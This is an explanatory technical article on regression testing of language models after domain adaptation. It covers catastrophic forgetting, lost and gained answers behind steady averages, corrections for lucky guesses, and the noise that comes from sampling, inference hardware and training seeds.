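# Regression testing of general capabilities after domain adaptation of language models

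## What it means for an adapted model to regress

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large and varied body of text, then trains it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Companies that want a model for law, medicine, programming or their own documents usually take a finished model and train it further on material from their field, which practitioners call domain adaptation. The model usually gets better at the intended work, but it can also get worse at things the training was not meant to change, such as arithmetic, Portuguese, keeping to a requested layout or refusing dangerous requests.

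Regression testing checks whether domain adaptation has weakened a model's general capabilities. A team runs the same tests on the model before adaptation (the original model) and after adaptation (the adapted model), and holds back the release if the adapted model has lost too much capability.

### Methods of adaptation

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict words in raw text, but uses text from one field. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tried this with biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews, and found that it improved results on classification tasks from those fields.

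Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. For instance, a law firm might supply several thousand questions, each with the memo a good associate would write. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this stage mostly teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. That matters for regression because examples that are all brief and in English may teach the model brevity and English along with the law.

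Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response in each pair more probable. The common method is DPO (direct preference optimization), which doesn't need a separate model to score responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model trained on human rankings. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on a language model for statistics, describes the use of such a reward model.

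LoRA (low-rank adaptation) concerns which numbers training may change, and a team can combine it with any of these methods. Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) because retraining every weight of a very large model costs too much. Take one weight matrix W of the original model, with k rows and d columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with k rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, where r is small. For an input x the layer then computes

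y = Wx + BAx.

If k and d are both 4,096 and r is 16, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have about 131,000. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so at the first step of training the adapted model is exactly the original model. To use the model, engineers add the product BA to W, so it needs no more compute than the original. Every input, legal text or not, passes through W + BA, so old behaviour can change even though W was frozen during training.

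All these methods face the same old problem because new learning and old learning share weights. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the extreme case, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new sums, the network's accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

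French's review includes two later findings that make forgetting look less severe. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, which suggests that part of the knowledge had survived in the weights, though later work found cases where it had not. When researchers first trained a network on a broad sample from a well-structured domain, the interference disappeared, because new items then resembled old ones. The very broad initial training of language models may be one reason they tend to lose capabilities partially and unevenly, which is harder to notice than a collapse.

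### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring responses, and the score is usually the share of items on which the model succeeds. To produce the score, a template turns each item into a prompt, the model writes a response, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with the key. For multiple-choice questions, Lambert describes an alternative in which the tester reads the probability the model assigns to each option instead of having it write a response. The two procedures can give different scores for the same weights. A score therefore depends on the prompt, the scoring rule and the way of generating text, as well as on the model.

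Three benchmarks will serve as running examples. One of them, MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tests knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, physics and history. Most questions have ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. The prompt includes five worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a letter as its answer. A program finds that letter by searching for it after the phrase "answer is". The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

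IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as rules about punctuation, capital letters or the language of the reply. Its score is a pass rate, and a response can pass even if everything else about it is wrong.

The third is a refusal benchmark. HarmBench, a common one, consists of harmful requests, and the score is the share the model refuses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so testers also use harmless requests to check for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

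### The regression test in software, and where it breaks

Regression testing comes from software engineering. The testing profession's standard glossary, reproduced by the testing company imbus in *regression testing*, defines it as testing after a change to find defects introduced or uncovered "in unchanged areas of the software". For example, a programmer who repairs the tax calculation also reruns the tests for the address book. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, and according to *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), a single failure reliably indicates a fault.

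A single failure indicates much less with language models. One reason is that models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, point out that outputs still vary somewhat at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token. When Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each, some prompts produced responses that passed every check in one run and failed in another. Another reason is that almost any further training changes individual predictions, some for the better and some for the worse. Ma and colleagues conclude, and Muse and colleagues agree, that each test should evaluate a slice, meaning a group of related items, and fail when the slice's score moves beyond a threshold.

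A second difficulty is that a general language model, unlike the tax program, has no written specification. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, considered unit tests infeasible for such models because their uses are open-ended and their internals do not divide into parts that can be tested separately. Chishti and colleagues want the team that deploys the model to write its own requirements. For a coding assistant, they suggest a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting in every structured output, and no security violations. Such a list covers only the uses the team has thought of, so the original model's behaviour has to serve as the specification for all other uses.

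The original model is a flawed baseline because it has faults and habits that the team may want to remove. Adaptation is meant to change the model, so a test that required identical output would fail every successful adaptation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of high-value cases and a comparison that ignores differences in wording. The comparison checks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weakened refusal or a leak of sensitive data.

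### Regression, silent loss and gate

A regression is a loss, relative to the original model, of something the adapted model is still supposed to do. A team can use benchmarks to measure the loss, but it has to decide for itself what the model is still supposed to do. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal and medical adaptation led from Thomson Reuters, defines forgetting similarly, as systematic drift from the original model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it follows instructions. The study adds that some drift reflects a trade-off that is desirable in one application but not in another.

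A silent loss is a regression that does not show up in the scores a team watches. For example, Thede and colleagues trained a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion weights on legal data. Relative to the original model, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but fell by 16.4% on tests in other languages. A team watching only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have concluded that legal training had not harmed the model.

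The imagined team missed the loss because nobody tested other languages. A team can also miss a loss on a test it does run. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro in which an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor wrongly named the howler monkey. The average score won't reveal such losses if the successor gets enough other questions right that the older model got wrong.

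A gate is a test result that a model must meet before release. Chishti and colleagues use the term for a check that compares results in each risk category with thresholds from the team's requirements and blocks the update if any category falls short. In regression testing, the threshold is usually set relative to the original model's score. If that model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro and the team has decided in advance to tolerate a loss of two points (the margin), the adapted model must score at least 68%. The legal Qwen model would have passed this gate and a similar one on IFEval despite its multilingual loss.

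### Three hard cases

If a model writes shorter answers after legal training, whether it has regressed depends on whether the answers also lost content, since lawyers may prefer a short answer. Thede and colleagues measured verbosity and content separately, using a judge model (a model that scores another model's responses) to check which expected statements a response contained. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the Llama models' responses were 35.8% less verbose and covered 14.1% less. The Qwen models' responses were 3.4% less verbose and covered 0.9% less. For any team that needs complete answers, the Llama models had regressed. The Qwen result looks more like a change of style, which a team could reasonably accept.

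Suppose a medical model answers drug dosage questions that the original model refused, so its score drops on a refusal benchmark that includes them. If the users are hospital pharmacists, the old refusals were over-refusals and the training was meant to remove them. If the same weights also serve a public website, where the team still wants the model to refuse some of these questions, the change is a regression. The team has to decide this before it sees the results, preferably in writing, because afterwards almost any lost refusal can be explained as intended. It also has to score the dosage questions separately from the rest of the refusal test, because a single refusal rate would mix intended answers about doses with unwanted help with poisons.

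In the last case, the model still knows a fact but no longer gives it in the requested format. MMLU-Pro handles this badly because its scoring program picks an option at random when it cannot find a letter in the response. A model that would otherwise score 70% scores about 64% if a tenth of its responses are unreadable, and the drop looks like lost knowledge. If someone still needs the format, as any software that reads the answers does, this is a regression in following instructions. Adding physics questions to the training data would address the wrong problem.

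### The baseline

An adapted model has to be compared with the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which adaptation started. A model family typically includes a raw version, one or more instruction-trained versions and several updates, and any of them could be mistaken for the starting point. If a team adapts an instruction-trained model but compares the result with the raw one, gains from the developer's instruction training can hide losses from the team's own training. Even nearly identical checkpoints differ in which items they get right. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same small language model, BERT, twice, changing only the random seed, and on four language tasks the second version got between 2.3% and 4.2% of the items wrong that the first had right. Such differences would look like effects of adaptation if the adapted model were compared with a closely related checkpoint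 instead of its own starting point. For a similar reason, *ReCatcher* (2025), a study of regression in code generation, favored variants produced by a single adaptation step.

Measuring regression requires running the original model again rather than relying on its published scores. Lambert reports that scores of recent reasoning models vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points with a constant test setup, and that a different prompt or sampling setting can change them further. Laboratories seldom disclose these details in full.

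Changing the prompt can reverse the result of a comparison. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 at spotting toxic comments. Between the versions, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with two examples added to the prompt. The comparison under identical prompts has to come first, because users will bring the prompts they already have. Testing each model with the prompt that suits it best is a fair way to measure what it is able to do.

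Decoding settings, which control how the model generates text, include the temperature and the maximum length of a response. A response that hits the length limit is cut off before its answer and counts as wrong, so Sheng and Lu excluded such responses. If the original model ran with a higher limit than the adapted one, part of the gap between their scores would come from the difference in limits.

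The serving software, which runs the model and delivers its responses, can also change the model's behaviour. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 while the interface stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. A team that tested its original model in spring and its adapted model in autumn could mistake a fault like these for damage from training, so it should rerun both models on the same software. With LoRA, the team can also check its test setup by running an adapter whose matrix B is still zero. This adapter leaves the original model unchanged, so if its scores differ from the original's by more than the usual variation between runs, the test setup is the cause.

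## Correct answers lost behind a steady average

When a team gives the same test to the original and the adapted model, each item ends in one of four ways. Both models get it right (a kept answer), only the original model does (a lost answer), only the adapted model does (a gained answer), or neither does. Take a test of 1,000 multiple-choice items on which both models score 80%. The results might look like this:

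| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 720 kept | 80 lost | 800 |
| Original model wrong | 80 gained | 120 never right | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The original model's score consists of kept and lost answers, and the adapted model's score consists of kept and gained answers. The change in score is therefore gains minus losses, which here is zero, even though the flip rate is 16%. The team can't work out the flip rate from the two scores alone, because the adapted model got 200 items wrong and any number of those, from none to all, could be lost answers. To count the losses, the team has to keep both models' results for every item.

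Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion weights on 256 medical exam questions. They then tested it on school science, ambiguous pronouns, everyday physics and arithmetic word problems. On average over these four tasks and two training runs, 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right. The average score rose by only 0.05 percentage points, even though about one answer in 14 had switched between right and wrong.

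### Two ways to count the losses

The 80 lost answers in the table are 8% of all items, but 10% of the 800 items that the original model got right. If the original model had got only 400 right, the same 80 would still be 8% of all items, but 20% of its correct answers. Cho and colleagues also measure against the initially correct answers when they report retention, the percentage of those answers that stay correct.

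If lost answers are reported as a share of all items, a team can subtract that share from the gained share to get the change in the score. But the lost share can never exceed the original model's score. On a very hard test, a model has few correct answers to lose, so even severe damage produces a small number. Lost answers as a share of originally correct answers are closer to what users experience, since this share estimates the chance that an answer they rely on today will be wrong after the update.

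A small drop in a model's average score can hide a much larger loss of correct answers. Cho and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen 3 model on a stance classification task at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, the average score on the four other tasks fell by 0.1 points and the model lost 3% of its correct answers. At a rate 30 times higher, the average fell by 3 points, which a team might tolerate, but the model lost almost 18% of its correct answers. It also improved less on the new task at the higher rate, gaining 9.7 points instead of 12.0. Each of these figures is an average of only two runs.

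The share of correct answers lost is unstable when the original model gets few items right. If it got 20 right, losing one changes the share by five percentage points. In one comparison, Cho and colleagues left out tasks on which the original model had fewer than 200 correct answers.

### From image classifiers to language models

The practice of counting lost answers comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) considered a photo manager whose new version mislabels pictures that the old version labelled correctly. They called each lost answer a negative flip and defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test items.

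Two of their comparisons show why they wanted a separate measure. In the first, two copies of an image classifier differed only in the random numbers from which training had started. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would lose correct answers on about 5.2% of them. In the second, a far more accurate successor to AlexNet, an early classifier, still got 3% of the images wrong that AlexNet had got right. Replacing a model can therefore lose correct answers even when the overall score stays the same or rises.

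Because the negative flip rate depends on how accurate the models are, Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative version:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old model's accuracy × new model's error rate)

The denominator is the loss expected if the two models' errors were independent. In the 1,000-item example it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, so a loss of 8% gives a relative rate of 50%. Yan and colleagues trained a small classifier twice and found a relative rate of about 30%. Relative rates let a team compare losses on an easy test with losses on a hard one.

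In an experiment close to domain adaptation, they started the new model from the old model's weights and trained it further on additional data, and it still lost some correct answers. They reduced the losses by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra emphasis on images the old one had labelled correctly. When they trained the small classifier a second time this way, losses fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, and the error rate rose by only 0.2 points.

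Xie and colleagues extended the measure to language tasks in 2021. When they retrained BERT with a new random seed, it lost some correct answers on a paraphrase recognition task but got the same score. Switching to a larger BERT improved accuracy on recognizing duplicate questions by 0.35 points but lost 2.82% of the items, eight times the gain. The retrained BERT matters most for interpreting lost answers, because there was no reason to think it had become less able. Some items are so close to the limit of a model's ability that almost any change in the weights can switch its answer between right and wrong.

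*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, extended the idea to models that write text. It covers the case where a company has trained a LoRA adapter for its own task and must train another when the underlying model gets a new version. When Echterhoff and colleagues moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2 in this way, accuracy at choosing the best continuation of a passage went from 72.74% to 72.91%. On 10.27% of all items, the old model was right and the new one was wrong. The new model must therefore have corrected 10.44%, so about a fifth of all items switched between right and wrong.

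They found more lost answers where the two versions had similar scores. Part of that pattern comes from measuring losses as a share of all test items. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy on the same test rose from 32% to 70%, and only 2.5% of the items were lost, but Phi 1 had few correct answers to lose. As a share of correct answers, the losses were about 8% for Phi and 14% for Llama, a much smaller difference than when they are measured as a share of all items.

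Echterhoff and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another because, they reasoned, people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, and new mistakes upset those habits. Summaries are rarely simply right or wrong, so they counted every case where the new summary shared fewer words with a reference summary than the old one did. By that count, Llama 2 did worse on 49% of dialogues, even though its average rose slightly. But the count includes even trivial drops, and if two equally good writers were compared this way, each would score lower than the other about half the time. A team that tests written answers needs to set a minimum drop that counts as a loss.

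To reduce the number of lost answers, they trained the new adapter further with both the old and the new model as teachers. The adapter learned from the old model where it predicted the wrong next token, and from the new model everywhere else. In the Llama case, this cut lost answers from 10.3% to 6.1% of items and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The method helped little where the old model was poor. On school mathematics, where Phi 1 got only 3% right, it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points.

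None of these loss rates applies directly to domain adaptation. Most of the comparisons involve separately trained models or a new underlying model. An adapted model starts from the original's weights, so it should stay closer to the original, other things being equal.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests, a model can pick the right answer by chance. If it does so before adaptation and picks a wrong one afterwards, the test counts a lost answer even though no knowledge was lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposed a correction that needs only the scores before and after adaptation and the number of options.

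They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Let a be its accuracy and x the share of items it gets right by luck. The wrong answers, 1 − a, are all unlucky guesses, so guesses of both kinds make up x + (1 − a) of the test. Since a random guess is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k,

(1 − a) / (x + 1 − a) = (k − 1)/k,

which gives x = (1 − a)/(k − 1). With four options, there is one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. A loss by chance requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it. If the two events are independent, the expected share of such losses is

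chance losses = ((1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)) × (1 − accuracy after).

Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of answers expected to be lost by chance from the observed share of lost answers and set any negative result to zero. They do the same for gained answers, since the expected shares of chance gains and chance losses are equal.

In the 1,000-item example, suppose each item has four options. The original model got 200 items wrong, which implies that about 67 of its 800 correct answers were right by chance. The adapted model is wrong on 20% of items, so it would be expected to miss about 13 of those 67. Chance therefore explains 1.3 points of the 8% of items lost, leaving 6.7 points. The paper's own example gives the wrong corrected loss. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with a raw loss of 10%, and the paper gives the corrected loss as "about 6%". Its formula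 puts chance losses at (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2 points, which leaves 8. The 2026 conference version repeats the 6% figure.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes independence. It multiplies the number of lucky guesses by the adapted model's error rate over the whole test, but the items a model had to guess at before training are usually hard for it afterwards too. Suppose the model still knew the same 733 items after training and guessed afresh at the other 267. Three quarters of its 67 lucky guesses would now be wrong, so it would lose 50 correct answers, whereas the formula gives 13. The correction would count the difference as 3.7 points of forgetting, although the model had forgotten nothing.

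When real models guess repeatedly, they often favor the same option instead of guessing independently each time, which makes chance losses rarer. The subtraction can therefore be too small or too large, and a corrected figure of a few points is weak evidence on its own.

### What further training cost

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training. They divided 12 public benchmarks into about 100 subdomains and sorted those into nine groups, such as logic, liberal arts and mathematics. The conference version classifies a loss of 10% to 20% of items as moderate and any smaller loss as low.

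Five of the models were general Qwen 2.5 models that Alibaba had pretrained further on a single domain, four on code and one on mathematics. The table gives the corrected results. The last column divides the losses by the share of items the original model really knew, estimated with the guessing formula.

| Adapted model | Known before | Lost | Gained | Lost, as share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
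| Code, 3 billion weights | 50.9% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 13% |
| Code, 7 billion | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Code, 14 billion | 71.8% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Code, 32 billion | 74.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 9% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 60.4% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 21% |

The code models' losses were low by the paper's standard, but gains on other items offset much of them in the average. On logic, the 7-billion-parameter code model lost 9.5% of the items and gained 9.7%, while the share it was counted as knowing fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 51.9%.

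Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. The trend appears after adjusting for the larger models' higher initial accuracy. As a share of all items, the losses don't fall steadily with size, since the 14-billion-weight model lost the most among the code models. The trend is clearer in another of their comparisons, in which the code models were trained to follow instructions and the losses fell from 13.0% of items at 3 billion weights to 8.4% at 32 billion.

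The mathematics model fared worst in the liberal arts, a group that includes history, law and philosophy, where it lost 20.0% of the items and gained 1.6%. Even on the mathematics items it lost more than it gained, 7.5% against 4.3%. The testers had to limit this model to about 4,000 tokens, compared with about 32,000 for the original model, so some of the losses might reflect answers that were cut short. The token limit can't explain the liberal arts result, because all of those items came from a benchmark on which these models answered without writing out their reasoning.

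Results varied far more among models trained on worked solutions after instruction tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a large set of mathematics solutions lost 28.8% of all items, more than half of those it had previously answered correctly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming solutions lost 17.7%. OpenThinker3, a model of the same size trained on a broader mix, lost 8.4% and gained 9.7%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that narrow training data does more harm, though they also found that some of the losses were badly formatted answers. The models differed in too many other ways to confirm this, and the researchers found no single factor that explained the results.

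The results by group need some care. The authors grouped subdomains partly because they showed similar patterns of loss, so agreement within a group isn't independent evidence. The culture group, which shows some of the largest losses in the study, also has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films.

Harmon and colleagues also tested merging, a low-compute remedy that averages the weights of the original and adapted models. It worked moderately well for an earlier OpenThinker model. Compared with the unmerged version, the better of two mixtures lost 6.6% of the items on one broad knowledge test and gained 12.1%. Merging worked badly for OpenThinker3. Compared with the original model, its mixtures lost between 26% and 34% of all items on the same test after the correction for guessing, and they often repeated words without reaching an answer. Other researchers have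 reported better results from merging eight or more models. Harmon and colleagues merged only two, so their finding that merging is unreliable applies to this simple form.

### Whether one answer can replace another

Harmon and colleagues object to average scores on principle. They argue that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. If they are right, a team should never use gains to offset losses.

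The argument is strong for facts. A pharmacist who needs the maximum dose of one drug isn't helped if the model now gets that dose wrong and another drug's dose right. The two facts have different users and consequences, and nobody can derive one from the other.

The argument is much weaker for arithmetic. Suppose the original model got 47 × 36 right and 52 × 38 wrong, and the adapted model does the reverse. Both items measure the same skill, and the swap gives no reason to think that skill has changed. A user who asks for another product is about as likely to get a correct answer as before. When problems are interchangeable, the average is the right summary, and the number of lost answers mostly reflects how many problems are at the edge of the model's ability.

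Most tests mix the two kinds, so it helps to look at what the lost items have in common. If the 80 lost and 80 gained answers in the example are spread across topics in the same proportions, the team can reasonably treat them as an exchange. If 60 of the lost items involve percentages and most of the gained ones involve geometry, the model has probably become worse at percentages. Sorting both lists by topic, language and answer format will often reveal such a pattern, and the team can then track the affected category separately.

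Even with facts, the specific questions on the list matter less than they seem to. A benchmark may use a few dozen virology questions to represent the thousands that users could ask. If the model lost 7% of the benchmark questions, it has probably lost a similar share of the untested virology. Retraining it on the lost questions would restore the test score but leave most of the damage in place.

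Losing correct answers on some items while gaining them on equivalent ones can still cause trouble where people or programs depend on particular answers. An accounting tool that sends the model the same 50 calculations every night will break if five of them go wrong, however well the model does on others. The team that runs the tool should put those 50 calculations in its regression suite and treat each newly wrong answer as a failure.

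### Flips that come from sampling

A serious objection to the figures from Harmon and colleagues is that the models' answers were partly random, because the testers used a temperature of 0.6. If both models solve a problem 70% of the time and each attempts it once, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the test records a lost answer and an equal chance that it records a gained one. The guessing correction doesn't remove these flips, because it treats every item as either known or guessed blindly, and neither is true of a problem that a model solves 70% of the time.

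Running the unchanged original model twice and counting the flips would directly show how many happen at random. Harmon and colleagues report no such run. The standard deviations they give for the total losses of the five domain-pretrained models are at most 0.4 points, so the totals are repeatable. But each repetition contains roughly the same number of random flips, so averaging doesn't remove them.

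The nearest substitute for a repeated run is INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that seems hardly to have changed with further reinforcement learning. After the correction, it lost 1.3% of the items and gained 1.4%. This suggests that random flips probably add no more than about a point for a strong model on these tests. Smaller models are unsure of more items and should flip more often, but the losses of 12.9% and 28.8% after mathematics training are too large to dismiss as random flips. The 6% to 8% in the code models probably includes some real loss, but measuring how much would require a repeated run.

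The objection does not apply to some of the other evidence. On three of their four tasks, Cho and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, which involves no random choice. Echterhoff and colleagues scored their multiple-choice tests in the same way. The flips on those tests came from changes in the weights, but the retrained BERT shows that such changes can flip borderline items without making a model less able.

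Testing a model several times on each item gives a finer measure than marking one attempt right or wrong. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) followed a Qwen model through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 training steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. Part of that rise would occur without any forgetting, because the more often a model attempts a problem it solves half the time, the more likely it is to have solved it at least once.

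The researchers therefore also looked at training problems that the model had earlier solved in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 later checks (21%), the model solved the problem in some attempts and failed in others. But with 16 attempts per check, a problem with a constant success rate of 98.5% would also give mixed results about 21% of the time, so many of these apparent regressions may have been very small or absent.

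*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to reduce this bias. The researchers collected 160 responses to each prompt at each stage of training and split them randomly in half. They used one half to find the gains and the other to measure the later losses, so a lucky set of responses could not inflate both. They repeated the split 100 times and averaged the results. The method may understate real forgetting, but a loss that remains clearly above zero is unlikely to come from sampling alone.

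## Telling a real loss from evaluation noise

Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 test items right and the adapted model gets 680. The two-point drop may mean that training weakened the model, but it could also be due to chance. Scores vary with the choice of test items, the random choices a model makes as it writes, small numerical differences between servers, and the random numbers used in training. A statistical test on one adapted checkpoint can account for the choice of items, the randomness in the model's writing, and part of the difference between servers, but not for variation in training, which takes more than one training run to measure.

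### Items and answers

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and estimates how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the pool. When every answer is either right or wrong, the typical distance, called the standard error, is

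standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

for a score s on n items. A score of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points on 1,000 items and 0.4 points on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% interval, which for the smaller test runs from 67.2% to 72.8%.

Treating benchmark questions as a sample from a larger, imaginary pool suits regression testing because users will ask questions that are not on the benchmark. It doesn't suit a fixed job such as the accounting tool's 50 nightly calculations, where the test covers the whole job and only the answers can vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same exception for a driving test with public questions.

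Testing each item several times reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers at temperatures above zero. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. In that case, averaging two attempts per item instead of making one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

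Repeating the evaluation may help more when the two models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to compare two training runs started from the same checkpoint. The standard error due to variation in the models' answers was about six times the standard error due to the choice of tasks.

Setting the temperature to zero takes less compute than averaging repeated attempts, but Miller advises against it unless users will also get the model at that setting. In a true/false version of his example, a model at temperature zero always gets an item right if its chance of success was above one half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This triples the variance between items, so the total variance is as large as with one random attempt per item, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it. Giving both models the same random seed doesn't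 help either, since a fixed seed reproduces choices only when the models are identical. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the probability the model gives to the right option, which removes sampling noise altogether.

### Different answers from the same weights

Even at temperature zero, rounding can make the same weights produce different answers on different servers. Many models compute with a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show how the order of addition changes the result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008 in BF16, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small on its own to change the rounded result.

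The order of such additions depends on how the server organizes its work. Servers process requests in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch size as the largest source of differences between runs. A post by the lab Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes this variation to the load on the server, which no single user controls. Splitting a model across a different number of chips also changes its outputs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

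A rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two candidates are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two responses differed from that word on.

One study ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 other mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on AIME and fell to 0.12 points on the larger set.

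Some serving programs now offer a mode meant to give identical results whatever the batch. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes by comparing, bit for bit, the raw scores a model uses to pick its next token. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches through vLLM, a widely used serving program. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 177 of 296 comparisons matched by default, and all 296 matched in the special mode. For a small Gemma model, only 193 or 242 of the 296 matched in the special mode, depending on the attention software. A mismatch in the last bits often leaves the text unchanged, but a team can't assume that the mode works for its model without checking.

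Such modes are also slow. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's version more than doubles response time, while keeping the batch layout fixed instead adds only about 5% to 7%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs exact reproducibility can cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, which may be why operators mostly reserve it for debugging and verification. A regression suite is a form of verification, and no customers are waiting for its results, so the slowdown matters less.

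Exact reproducibility doesn't make a result more certain. If a model is almost undecided between two answers, a reproducible setup always gives the same one, but a tiny, harmless change in the weights could still reverse it. A statistical test can account for rounding differences that raise the scores of some answers and lower others, but it can't distinguish a real loss from a server fault that lowers most of them, so both models should run on the same hardware and software.

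### Variation between training runs

Supervised fine-tuning uses random numbers to shuffle the examples and, with LoRA, to initialize one of the added matrices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and ran one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 items at temperature zero. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or training method. They give the usual error bar for a test of that size as ±3.4 points.

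The weak model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and it did much worse at logic. A user of that model would have been worse off, so a regression test should flag it. Seed variation is noise when the team wants to know whether its training data or method causes losses in general, but it is not an error in measuring that one checkpoint. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7.

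Other tasks show seed effects of similar size. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five fine-tuning seeds on COPA, a causal reasoning test, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

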